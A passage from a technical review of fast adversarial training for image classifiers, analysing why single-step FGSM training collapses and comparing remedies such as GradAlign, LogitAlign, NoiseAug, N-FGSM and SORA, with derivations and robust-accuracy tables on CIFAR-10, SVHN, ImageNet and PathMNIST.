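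The other term is much better at small budgets. A unit switches off only if the noise outweighs its input $\langle w, z\rangle$, which by Hoeffding's inequality has probability at most $e^{-\langle w, z\rangle^2/(2\varepsilon^2\|w\|^2)}$. Most inputs are large compared with a budget of a few grey levels, so few units switch. In simulations with 100 patches and four filters, alignment stayed between 0.7 and 1 for budgets up to 0.1, whereas the trained four-filter network had an alignment of 0.12 after its collapse.

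The ResNet-18's alignment also started high, at 0.85, although the lemma does not cover deep networks. The lemma also does not explain why training later moves the weights to values that give low alignment.

### The relation to CURE

CURE penalises any change in the gradient between two points. GradAlign penalises part of that change. For a small displacement $n$, the gradient at the new point is approximately $g + Hn$. Split $Hn$ into a component $(Hn)_{\parallel g}$ along the gradient and a component $(Hn)_{\perp g}$ at right angles to it. The parallel component makes the gradient longer or shorter, while the perpendicular component turns it through an angle of about

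$$\varphi \approx \frac{\|(Hn)_{\perp g}\|}{\|g\|}.$$

Since $1 - \cos\varphi \approx \varphi^2/2$ for small angles, the two penalties are

$$\text{GradAlign} \approx \frac{\|(Hn)_{\perp g}\|^2}{2\|g\|^2}, \qquad \text{CURE} \approx \|(Hn)_{\parallel g}\|^2 + \|(Hn)_{\perp g}\|^2.$$

GradAlign thus drops the parallel term and divides the rest by twice the squared length of the gradient. The left-hand formula is the rule from Teymourian and colleagues given earlier, and its error is third-order in the step length.

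On the twist, a displacement of $(0.01, 0)$ turns the gradient from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.2)$. The exact penalty is $1 - 1/\sqrt{1.04} = 0.0194$, and the approximation gives 0.02. At the FGSM point $(0.1, 0)$ the gradient is $(1, 2)$ and the exact penalty is 0.553. The approximation gives 2 there, so it should not be trusted across the whole box. With every penalty evaluated for the same FGSM step, the toy losses compare as follows:

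| Toy loss | IGR penalty | CURE penalty | GradAlign penalty | Rise under FGSM | Largest rise in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bend | 1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Twist | 1 | 4 | 0.553 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

GradAlign penalises only the twist, the one loss of the three on which FGSM misses the worst point. Its penalty is zero for the plane and the bend, so it seems a poor measure of vulnerability.

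GradAlign also penalises curvature strong enough to reverse the gradient, which can make FGSM step past the point of highest loss. The loss $x_1 - 8x_1^2$ climbs to 0.031 at $x_1 = 0.0625$ and then falls to 0.02 at the FGSM point. Beyond the peak the gradient points the opposite way, so the cosine is −1 and the penalty reaches its maximum of 2. Averaged over random points in the box, the penalty is 0.375. Teymourian and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in the loss of a collapsed network.

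GradAlign's random points can detect curvature that CURE, which checks only one direction, misses. One example is the loss $x_1 + 20x_2^2$, whose average GradAlign penalty is about 0.48 because almost any random displacement changes $x_2$ and turns the gradient.

In a real network, however, the loss tends to curve less in random directions than in the attack direction. Teymourian and colleagues found that gradient alignment was often higher at random points than along the attack, except during a collapse, when both were near zero. A random point is also closer to the image, at about 58% of the distance to the FGSM corner. These differences seem to matter little for training, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion got similar results when they used the FGSM point in the penalty instead of a random one.

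GradAlign also penalises some changes in gradient direction that don't affect the FGSM perturbation. The gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ have the same signs, so FGSM produces the same perturbation for both, but GradAlign's penalty for a change from one to the other is 0.106.

### Steepness and the need for adversarial examples

GradAlign mostly avoids the rescaling loophole that affects IGR and CURE, because the cosine doesn't depend on gradient length. With two classes, the factor $1-p_y$ that shrinks the loss gradient on confident images cancels in the cosine, so multiplying all logits by five leaves the penalty unchanged. With more classes, rescaling can change the gradient's direction, but only by changing the relative weights of the wrong classes.

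Because the penalty divides by the gradient's length, adding a steep slope to a twisted loss lowers the penalty even though the twist is unchanged. For example, $5x_1 + 20x_1x_2$ has the original twist but five times the slope. Its gradient turns only from $(5, 0)$ to $(5, 2)$ at the FGSM point, so the penalty is 0.072 instead of 0.553, although the largest rise in the box is now 0.7 instead of 0.3.

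A network trained with GradAlign alone could therefore lower its penalty by becoming more vulnerable. The loss on FGSM examples counteracts this, because FGSM then raises the loss by 0.5 instead of 0.1. Consistent with this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that GradAlign did not significantly improve robustness when they computed the classification loss on clean images. CURE gives considerable robustness with a clean loss, probably because its penalty also limits the size of the gradient.

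### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

The main experiments used a PreAct ResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18 that applies normalisation and the ReLU before each convolution. Training lasted 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 15 on SVHN, without early stopping. The figures below are accuracies under PGD-50-10 at the training budget, averaged over five runs:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
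|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS | 45.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% | 42.08% | 24.04% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% | 47.28% | 14.30% |
| PGD-2 with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% | 47.02% | 31.26% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% | 52.08% | 38.32% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse in all four settings, while plain FGSM training collapsed in all of them and FGSM-RS in three. The benefit is clearest at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where every other single-step method in the comparison had lost all robustness by the end of training. Stopping early would have only partly helped FGSM-RS, whose best checkpoint at that budget reached 22.24%.

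GradAlign's 2.5-point lead over FGSM-RS at 8/255 is much less certain. Each robust accuracy comes from 1,000 test images, so a single evaluation has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Under AutoAttack, the lead shrinks to 1.7 points (44.54% against 42.80%). GradAlign also had lower clean accuracy than FGSM-RS (81.00% against 84.32%), though clean accuracy was about as low with PGD-10 training, at 81.88%.

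Adding GradAlign to PGD-2 training brought no improvement on either dataset at 8/255, where two-step training does not collapse. At the larger budgets, PGD-2 alone collapsed in some runs but not others, with a standard deviation of 13 to 14 points. Adding GradAlign made the runs consistent and raised the average by 17 to 20 points.

GradAlign prevents collapse, but its single-step training is still less robust than PGD-10 training. The gap is 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 4.4 at 16/255, but 10 and 14 points on SVHN. At 12/255 on SVHN, GradAlign's robust accuracy of 24.04% is not far above the 18.50% a network would get by always predicting the most common digit.

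At 8/255, accuracy was 3.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD for GradAlign and 2.3 points lower for FGSM-RS, which gives little sign of gradient masking. At 16/255, GradAlign's accuracy fell more, from 28.88% to 20.56%, but PGD-based figures may be less reliable at that budget for every kind of adversarial training. For PGD-10 training, Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured 24.77% under AutoAttack, which is also far below the 33.24% under PGD in the table, although the two figures come from different runs.

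Andriushchenko and Flammarion also trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 and 32/255 to look for a budget at which GradAlign fails. Neither network collapsed, and their PGD-50-10 accuracies were 17.07% and 12.93%. The network trained at 32/255 classified just 23.07% of clean images correctly, so the experiment is useful only as a test of training stability.

### No gain on ImageNet

On ImageNet there was little for GradAlign to repair. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-50 at three budgets and measured accuracy under PGD-50-10:

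| Training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.1% | 30.6% | 20.6% |
| FGSM-RS | 41.1% | 27.8% | 0.1% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 41.4% | 30.5% | 20.3% |

Plain FGSM training did not collapse at any of these budgets. At 2/255 and 4/255, alignment declined gradually over the epochs, as it does in PGD training. GradAlign changed robust accuracy by less than a point but made training about three times slower.

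On ImageNet, FGSM-RS at 6/255 unexpectedly collapsed after about three epochs, while plain FGSM did not. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the random start allowed larger perturbation budgets. The ImageNet experiments took too much compute to repeat with several random seeds, so the result may be due to chance.

### The weight and the length of training

The weight $\lambda$ has to be large enough to stop the collapse, which occurred in some or all runs on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 when $\lambda$ was too small. Robust accuracy was highest at $\lambda = 2$ and fell slowly at larger values. It was at least 26% for values from 0.25 to 4, so $\lambda$ doesn't need precise tuning on this dataset.

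The best weight varies more between settings. At a budget of 8/255, it was 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on SVHN. For intermediate budgets, Andriushchenko and Flammarion interpolated on a logarithmic scale between the values they found for 8/255 and 16/255, and none of those runs collapsed.

They chose these weights on the test sets, which biases the reported accuracies upwards. The bias is probably small on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, because the results vary little around the best weight, and it cannot explain a difference between 28.88% and zero. It matters more for the 2.5-point lead at 8/255.

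With GradAlign, FGSM training at 8/255 did not collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs. Robust test accuracy still declined slightly as training got longer, while clean accuracy rose slightly. Rice and colleagues called this pattern robust overfitting, and aligning the gradients evidently does not prevent it.

### Later reruns

Teymourian and colleagues retrained GradAlign on several datasets and architectures, always with a weight of 0.2 and with FGSM-RS examples in place of plain FGSM ones. PathMNIST consists of small colour images of bowel tissue in nine classes. Average accuracies under AutoAttack over three runs at 8/255 were:

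| Dataset and network | FGSM-RS | With GradAlign | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 42.48% | 42.49% | 46.15% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.15% | 42.49% | 46.46% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.00% | 43.63% | 47.17% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct ResNet-18 | 0.00% | 20.67% | 22.88% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.00% | 7.74% | 25.20% |
| PathMNIST, PreAct ResNet-18 | 1.03% | 0.77% | 50.70% |

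On the architecture from the original experiments, FGSM-RS did not collapse and GradAlign made no difference. In the next three settings, GradAlign prevented collapse and came within about four points of PGD-10. On CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet, the results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points, and on PathMNIST GradAlign did not help.

Teymourian and colleagues then tried five weights between 0.2 and 1.0 on PathMNIST. The best gave 8.65% accuracy under PGD-10. They conclude that poor tuning doesn't fully explain the failure, but they didn't test high enough weights to establish that, because SVHN had needed a weight of 2.5 at the same budget. The experiment does show that a weight suited to CIFAR-10 can fail completely on another dataset. Finding a better one takes extra training runs, which use up some of the compute saved by single-step training.

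They also argue that GradAlign lowers clean accuracy by constraining the network in directions that no attacker would use. This is plausible because GradAlign penalises some harmless changes in gradient direction, but their own CIFAR-10 results offer little support. On the PreAct ResNet-18, clean accuracy was 82.40% with GradAlign and 82.61% without it.

GradAlign did somewhat better on CIFAR-10 in a separate comparison. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) retrained more than twenty fast methods on a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs. Each run averaged the network's weights during training and used held-out validation images to choose the final checkpoint. GradAlign reached 47.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.09% for FGSM-RS and 50.49% for PGD training with the same weight averaging. Over three runs, the standard deviation was 5.3 points for FGSM-RS and 0.6 for GradAlign, so much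 of the difference between them may come from instability in FGSM-RS. N-FGSM reached 47.77% without any penalty, and its difference from GradAlign is well within the variation between runs.

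## Aligning logits under noise (LogitAlign)

GradAlign prevents catastrophic overfitting in most settings, but it needs double backpropagation. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked which parts of the method they could drop. FGSM builds its perturbations from the input gradients that GradAlign aligns, so they guessed that a trainer could instead run FGSM from both the clean image and a noisy copy, then penalise differences between the network's logits on the two perturbed images. They call this penalty LogitAlign.

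### The loss and one training step

Let $\eta$ be random noise, $\delta_1$ the FGSM perturbation computed at the clean image $x$, and $\delta_2$ the one computed at $x + \eta$. Let $p$ and $q$ be the network's probabilities at $x + \delta_1$ and $x + \eta + \delta_2$. The training loss is

$$\ell(x + \delta_1) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

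The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and large when a class has high probability under $p$ but low probability under $q$. Despite the name LogitAlign, the penalty compares probabilities, so adding the same constant to every logit does not change it. The KL term has no adjustable weight.

One training step goes as follows:

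1. Draw $\eta$ and put $x$ and $x + \eta$ into one batch.
2. Run the network forwards and backwards on the batch to get both input gradients, and turn their signs into $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$.
3. Hold both perturbations fixed and run the network forwards on $x + \delta_1$ and $x + \eta + \delta_2$.
4. Compute the loss from the two outputs and backpropagate to the weights.

LogitAlign avoids double backpropagation because its loss contains only outputs. The gradients from step 2 enter the loss through their signs, which have zero derivative almost everywhere, so an ordinary backward pass is enough. Niu and colleagues put the training time at around half of GradAlign's.

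Several methods with similar names compare other outputs. Adversarial logit pairing, described in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019), matches the logits of a clean image to those of its adversarial example. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (2024) matches adversarial logits to those of images altered to make the network more confident. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) starts from the gap between the logits of FGSM and PGD examples. *Multi-Level Logit Distillation* trains a small network to match a larger one and does not involve adversarial attacks.

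### What the penalty constrains

The two examples that LogitAlign compares lie $v = \eta + \delta_2 - \delta_1$ apart. For a small $v$ and locally linear logits with Jacobian $J$,

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^\top J^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J\, v,$$

which contains the same Gauss–Newton matrix as the analysis of CURE. If the noise flips no gradient signs, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are equal and the penalty measures how sensitive the outputs are to noise. Where a sign does flip, the two attacks push that pixel in opposite directions, and $v$ grows. Changes in gradient direction that flip no signs add nothing to LogitAlign's penalty, although GradAlign penalises them.

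Unlike GradAlign, LogitAlign also penalises steepness. To apply it to the toy losses, read each formula as the amount by which the correct logit's lead over the wrong one shrinks. With two classes, the penalty is then about $\tfrac{1}{2}p_y(1 - p_y)$ times the squared gap between the formula's values at the two examples. Averaging the squared gap over noise drawn from the box gives:

| Toy formula | GradAlign penalty | Mean squared gap (LogitAlign) | Largest rise in the box |
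|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 0 | 0.083 | 0.5 |
| Bend | 0 | 0.011 | 0.14 |
| Twist | 0.553 | 0.099 | 0.3 |

LogitAlign penalises the plane almost as much as the twist. It also has CURE's rescaling loophole, because the factor $p_y(1 - p_y)$ shrinks quickly as confidence grows. The loophole is probably smaller here, since networks are usually less confident on FGSM examples than on clean images.

### The evidence for LogitAlign

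The direct evidence is one figure, in which Niu and colleagues plotted clean accuracy and PGD-50-10 accuracy over a training run for GradAlign, LogitAlign and some variants without alignment. LogitAlign matched or slightly exceeded GradAlign. The caption doesn't give the perturbation budget, but the accuracies are too low for 8/255, so it was probably 16/255.

LogitAlign does not appear in any of the paper's results tables. Niu and colleagues give no AutoAttack accuracy for it, no spread over repeated runs and no results on a second dataset. No other group seems to have published a test of it. This evidence is too weak to rank LogitAlign above GradAlign.

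### NoiseAug: noise without alignment

Niu and colleagues dropped LogitAlign almost as soon as they had introduced it, because they found something simpler. They replaced the KL term with a second cross-entropy term:

$$(1 - \lambda)\,\ell(x + \delta_1) + \lambda\,\ell(x + \eta + \delta_2).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is plain FGSM training. Collapse became less of a problem as $\lambda$ increased, and at $\lambda = 1$, which is NoiseAug, the result was comparable to LogitAlign. NoiseAug adds noise to the image, runs FGSM from the noisy image and trains the model on the resulting image with the correct label.

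If noise alone is enough, is the alignment term doing any work? A short calculation suggests that it is, but that NoiseAug does the same work without it. Let $\Delta z$ be the logits at the noisy FGSM example minus those at the clean one, and let $y$ have a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Substituting the definitions of cross-entropy and KL divergence gives

$$\underbrace{\ell(x + \eta + \delta_2)}_{\text{NoiseAug}} = \underbrace{\ell(x + \delta_1) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}_{\text{LogitAlign}} + (p - y)^\top \Delta z.$$

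This holds exactly, for any network and any noise. If the noise leaves each logit unchanged on average, the last term averages to zero, so the two methods minimise the same expected loss. Fitting the label at the noisy example then already includes the alignment penalty.

The last term matters when the noisy attack is consistently stronger, as one would expect at the start of a collapse. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.9 after FGSM from the clean image and 0.1 after FGSM from the noisy one. LogitAlign's loss is then 1.86 and NoiseAug's is 2.30, so NoiseAug penalises the failure somewhat more. The identity also gives LogitAlign some indirect support, because other groups have tested training on noisy FGSM examples many times.

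NoiseAug resembles FGSM-RS, which also adds noise before taking the gradient. FGSM-RS requires the noise and the step together to stay within the perturbation budget, whereas NoiseAug treats the noise as part of the image and limits only the step, so it can use more noise. With a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, uniform noise of up to one budget per colour value gave 16.36% accuracy under PGD-50-10, with a standard deviation of 13.39 points between runs. Noise of up to three budgets gave 29.40%, with a standard deviation of 0.33 points. That is slightly better than GradAlign, and it takes no more compute than plain FGSM training.

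Neither method helps when the attack is already strong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues added each one to PGD-10 training at 16/255 in an earlier version of the same paper, *Noise Augmentation Is All You Need For FGSM Fast Adversarial Training*. Robust accuracy fell from 33.24% to 31.28% with GradAlign and to 29.97% with NoiseAug.

### Is it just data augmentation?

Adding noise to images is an old way to get more varied training data, so perhaps any strong augmentation would prevent the collapse. Niu and colleagues tested this with Cutout, which blanks out a patch of the image, Mixup, which blends two images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another. The results of FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 were:

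| Augmentation | Clean | FGSM | PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.42% | 87.82% | 0.00% |
| Cutout | 58.07% | 72.53% | 0.00% |
| Mixup | 61.42% | 86.54% | 0.00% |
| CutMix | 70.78% | 72.64% | 0.00% |
| Noise | 59.18% | 36.44% | 29.40% |

Every network except the one trained with noise scored higher under FGSM than on clean images, a typical sign of catastrophic overfitting. But Cutout, Mixup and CutMix reduced robust overfitting, while noise had little effect on it.

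Both versions reach the same conclusion, but the control in the earlier one is much less convincing. Its networks trained without noise classified only 15% to 19% of clean images correctly, so they had hardly learned the task. The network trained without any augmentation averaged 6.82% accuracy under PGD, compared with 28.16% for training with noise, which is close to the later figure.

Niu and colleagues attribute the benefit to local linearity. They measured gradient alignment, the cosine that GradAlign maximises, during FGSM training at 8/255. Of the augmentations, only noise raised it considerably. Noise also raised it in ordinary training with no attack, so the increase isn't merely a by-product of avoiding collapse. They repeated the experiment with a four-filter network at 10/255, and a Laplace-like filter appeared under plain FGSM training but not with GradAlign or NoiseAug. This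 is plausible because a filter that responds strongly to pixel noise is a disadvantage when every training image is noisy.

The control shows that variety alone can't explain the result, but it leaves open explanations other than linearity. Cutout, Mixup and CutMix leave much of an image's fine texture intact, whereas noise can obscure it. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) proposes that single-step attacks leave a simple pattern in the training examples, which the network learns as a shortcut to the label. Giving every image in a batch the same random augmentation, such as the same rotation, produced similar overfitting, and adding different noise to each image prevented the collapse.

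"Unlearnable" datasets offer a parallel, since their publishers add small perturbations that networks learn instead of the content. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), a ResNet-18 trained on one such dataset reached 13.58% accuracy on clean images, and adding uniform noise to the training data raised this to 94.22%. Noise can evidently destroy a shortcut, but this result doesn't show whether it prevents catastrophic overfitting that way. The two accounts may be compatible, since a network that ignores fine patterns will probably also have steadier gradients.

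### N-FGSM

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, arrived at almost the same recipe in the same month. Their method is N-FGSM, the single-step rival to ELLE:

$$x + \eta + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x + \eta)\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{U}\big([-k, k]^d\big),$$

with $k = 2\varepsilon$ and $\alpha = \varepsilon$ by default. NoiseAug lists a larger step of $1.25\varepsilon$ but clips it back to $\varepsilon$, so the two methods differ only in the amount of noise, which is $3\varepsilon$ in NoiseAug's main experiments.

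De Jorge and colleagues started from the clipping in FGSM-RS. If the noise has already raised a pixel by $0.8\varepsilon$ and the gradient step would raise it further, clipping leaves only $0.2\varepsilon$ of the step. With more noise, clipping removes more of the attack, and the training examples look more like images with random noise. Without clipping, the network always trains on the full step.

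The success of this recipe complicates Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation of the random start, which was that it shortens the perturbation. The expected squared length of an N-FGSM perturbation is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 = d\left(\frac{k^2}{3} + \alpha^2\right),$$

or $\tfrac{7}{3}d\varepsilon^2$ with the default settings, compared with $d\varepsilon^2$ for FGSM and about $0.79\,d\varepsilon^2$ for FGSM-RS. With NoiseAug's $3\varepsilon$ it is $4d\varepsilon^2$. Longer perturbations can therefore be safer than short ones if the extra length is random. Shortening may still explain the success of FGSM-RS, which a shorter step without noise nearly matched.

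Noise and step size have to grow together. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under PGD-50-10 was:

| Noise $k$ | Step $\varepsilon$ | Step $1.25\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5\varepsilon$ | 47.93% | 0.00% |
| $\varepsilon$ | 48.16% | 49.68% |
| $2\varepsilon$ | 48.12% | 49.77% |

With noise of $\varepsilon$, a step of $1.5\varepsilon$ led to collapse again. Enlarging the FGSM step without adding noise never prevented collapse. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation worked as well as uniform noise, so the amount of noise seems to matter more than the shape of its distribution. Noise without an attack gave robustness only at small budgets.

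Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM and GradAlign had nearly equal accuracy at 8/255 (44.36% for N-FGSM and 44.11% for GradAlign), but N-FGSM led by 30.45% to 28.66% at 12/255. On ImageNet at 6/255, plain FGSM training collapsed to 0.08% accuracy under PGD-50-10, while FGSM-RS reached 16.49% and N-FGSM 17.12%. This reverses Andriushchenko and Flammarion's result at that budget, which makes it more likely that their result was due to chance.

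N-FGSM needs some tuning too. The default noise was too weak on SVHN at 12/255, and a WideResNet needed noise of $4\varepsilon$ on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. GradAlign was harder to tune on the WideResNet, and de Jorge and colleagues found no competitive setting for it on SVHN at 6/255 or above. On a long training schedule at 8/255, N-FGSM's robust accuracy fell from 48.48% at its best checkpoint to 36.56% at the end. The decline was gradual, so this was robust overfitting rather than a collapse. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) also found stable training with robust overfitting.

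### Does GradAlign reduce to noise?

Niu and colleagues conclude that noise is the essential ingredient of GradAlign and that the alignment is redundant. The identity above largely supports this for LogitAlign, but the claim goes too far for GradAlign. GradAlign uses the noisy copy only in its penalty, so removing the alignment would also remove the noise. It also works about as well when the penalty uses the FGSM point instead, so it doesn't depend on random noise. Noise and gradient alignment look more like two ways to smooth the loss surface than like a method and its simplification.

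*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces the sign step with a single-step attack based on an $\ell_p$ norm, without noise or an alignment penalty. A WideResNet trained this way on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs did not collapse at 8/255 or 16/255.

A penalty on outputs can still improve on noise alone if it compares different images. De Jorge and colleagues combined N-FGSM with the penalty from GAT, an earlier single-step method that matches the outputs on clean and adversarial images. At 8/255, PGD-50-10 accuracy rose from 48.12% to 51.80%. At 16/255 the gain was only 0.2 points, although GAT with its own weaker noise had collapsed to 1.25%. LogitAlign compares two adversarial examples, so it does not penalise differences from the clean image's outputs, and the identity gives no reason to expect a similar gain from adding it to N-FGSM.

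## Is lost linearity the cause of catastrophic overfitting?

GradAlign, ELLE and similar penalties rest on an argument with three premises:

1. FGSM finds the damaging perturbations only while the loss is nearly linear inside the box.
2. Catastrophic overfitting begins when the network loses this linearity.
3. A penalty that keeps the loss linear therefore prevents the collapse.

Smoothness penalties usually prevent catastrophic overfitting, but so do noise, varied step sizes and weight resets, none of which contain a linearity term. The penalties' success is therefore only weak evidence that lost linearity is the cause.

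### What FGSM needs from the loss

Let $e_{\max}$ again be the largest linear-fit error in the box. No perturbation can raise the loss above $\ell(x) + \varepsilon\|g\|_1 + e_{\max}$, and the loss at the FGSM point is at least $\ell(x) + \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - e_{\max}$. Subtracting gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}) \le 2e_{\max}.$$

Qin and colleagues measured linearity errors of around 0.1 in robust networks, so the bound limits PGD's advantage over FGSM to about 0.2. Their collapsed networks had errors of around 10, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. Near-linearity is therefore enough for FGSM to work, though the bend shows that it is not strictly necessary.

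The inequality implies that a network cannot resist FGSM and fail under PGD if $e_{\max}$ is close to zero. A collapsed network does both, so its loss must be strongly nonlinear, whatever caused the collapse. The near-perpendicular gradients that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found after collapse are therefore partly a restatement of it. Showing that lost linearity causes the collapse requires evidence from timing or, better, from an intervention.

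### Which signals move first

Teymourian and colleagues followed several measures through an FGSM training run on CIFAR-10. One of them, PertAlign, is their own:

$$\text{PertAlign} = \cos\big(g(x'),\, g(x'+\delta)\big), \qquad x' = x + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a random start and $\delta$ is the single-step perturbation. The trainer already computes the gradient at $x'$ to build the attack. The gradient at $x'+\delta$ comes from extending the backward pass of the weight update by one layer, to the pixels. PertAlign therefore costs almost nothing, whereas GradAlign's cosine needs an extra gradient.

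| Measure | When it starts to move |
|---|---|
| PertAlign and GradAlign's cosine | Around batch 3775 |
| ELLE's interpolation error | Around batch 3775, with a much later peak |
| Gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy | Around batch 3825 |
| Share of adversarial examples with a lower loss than their starting point | After the accuracies diverge |
| KL divergence between clean and adversarial outputs | After the accuracies diverge |

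The timing of the rise in ELLE's error is less certain than the table implies, because the paper's main text groups this error with the late signals and only the appendix places the rise at batch 3775.

This order fits the linearity argument, but a lead of 50 batches is weak evidence of causation. A cosine would probably move earlier even if both measures reflected the same change in the network, because it responds to any change in the gradient, while accuracy changes only when an image crosses the decision boundary.

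Pan found a longer warning, of 200 to 300 batches, during which the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32. Over the 3,000 batches before the collapse, the variance of this cosine rose at least 150-fold and successive values became more strongly correlated. Physicists and ecologists call this pattern critical slowing down, because a system close to a tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances.

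However, some images lose robustness well before the average does. Pan tracked 1,000 validation images and found that 16% of the initially robust ones failed at least 100 batches before the median image. These had a smaller margin between the correct logit and the highest incorrect one (median 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the others). An average cosine could start to fall simply because these images have already failed. To find out whether the cosine or robustness falls first, one would have to compare their timing image by image.

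### Overfitting to one step size

Teymourian and colleagues also describe the shape of the nonlinearity. They ran attacks of several sizes on a network that had collapsed during FGSM training at 8/255. The last two columns show a network trained with PGD-10 for comparison.

| Attack budget | Collapsed: FGSM | Collapsed: PGD | PGD-trained: FGSM | PGD-trained: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% | 70.50% |
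| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% | 63.10% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% | 45.94% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% | 30.32% |

An FGSM step of 3/255 reduces the collapsed network's accuracy far more than a step of 5/255, which reflects the rise and fall in the loss described earlier. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting. They argue that training with a large step of fixed size lets the network lower its loss at that distance without lowering it at shorter distances. When they trained with a larger budget, the peak in FGSM accuracy moved to larger steps, as their explanation predicts. They found the same pattern on two medical datasets, but no consistent pattern after ordinary training.

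A fixed step size can't be the whole cause. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced PGD perturbations onto the corners of the box, every colour value changed by exactly the budget, and training remained stable. A fixed size seems dangerous only when the attack also takes a single step without evaluating any points along the way.

SORA, the training method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, adapts the step size to the curvature. For a quadratic loss, the best step in the direction $s = \text{sign}(g)$ is

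$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - s^\top g'/\|g\|_1},$$

where $g'$ is the gradient after a trial step of size $\alpha$. Take the toy loss $x_1 - 8x_1^2$, which FGSM overshoots. Its slope is 1 at the origin and −0.6 after a step of 0.1, so the formula gives $0.1/1.6 = 0.0625$, exactly where the loss peaks. If the slope has not fallen, SORA uses the largest step it allows. In practice it replaces the numerator with a constant, estimates the slope ratio from earlier batches and draws each colour value's step at random between zero and $\alpha^*$.

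In SORA's ablation on PathMNIST, adapting to curvature mattered far more than randomly varying the perturbations. Removing the random draw lowered PGD-10 accuracy only from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the adaptation lowered it to 17.23%. This conflicts with Teymourian and colleagues' view that much of SORA's success comes from variety in the perturbations. On CIFAR-10, however, SORA allowed the maximum step almost throughout training, so the adaptation had little effect there.

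### Training examples that lower the loss

With slightly more curvature, an attack can backfire completely. The loss $x_1 - 12x_1^2$ is 0.02 lower at the FGSM point than at the origin, even though the gradient pointed uphill. Lin, Yu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, define an abnormal adversarial example as one whose loss is lower after the gradient step than before it:

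$$\ell(x+\eta+\delta) < \ell(x+\eta).$$

They counted these examples during FGSM-RS training on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. A few appeared before the collapse, and the loss around them was already less linear than around other examples. Their number rose 19-fold in the epoch of the collapse. Within that epoch, robust accuracy fell to nearly zero in 18 batches while the count rose from 0 to 70.

Lin and colleagues propose a vicious circle in which a slightly distorted loss produces abnormal examples, training on them distorts the loss further, and the next batches contain more of them. This explains the speed of the collapse better than nonlinearity alone does. When they tested the idea by leaving abnormal examples out of training, the collapse was delayed but not prevented. Training on these examples therefore seems to speed up a process that something else starts. That interpretation also fits the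 order of signals described above, in which abnormal examples become common only after robustness has begun to fall.

### Drifting weights

Pan looks for the cause in the network's weights. The training run kept a moving average $\bar{w}$ of the weights $w$, and Pan measured the network at points on the straight line between them:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha(w - \bar{w}).$$

Pan did this for 12 pairs of checkpoints from around the collapse, recomputing the attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path, and it was no lower at the collapsed end. On the paths that ended after the collapse, the network lost 69% to 77% of its PGD-10 robustness, with the sharp fall starting 60% to 80% of the way along. Pan concludes that the training loss is almost flat in this direction, so gradient noise can push the weights out of the robust region and nothing brings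 them back.

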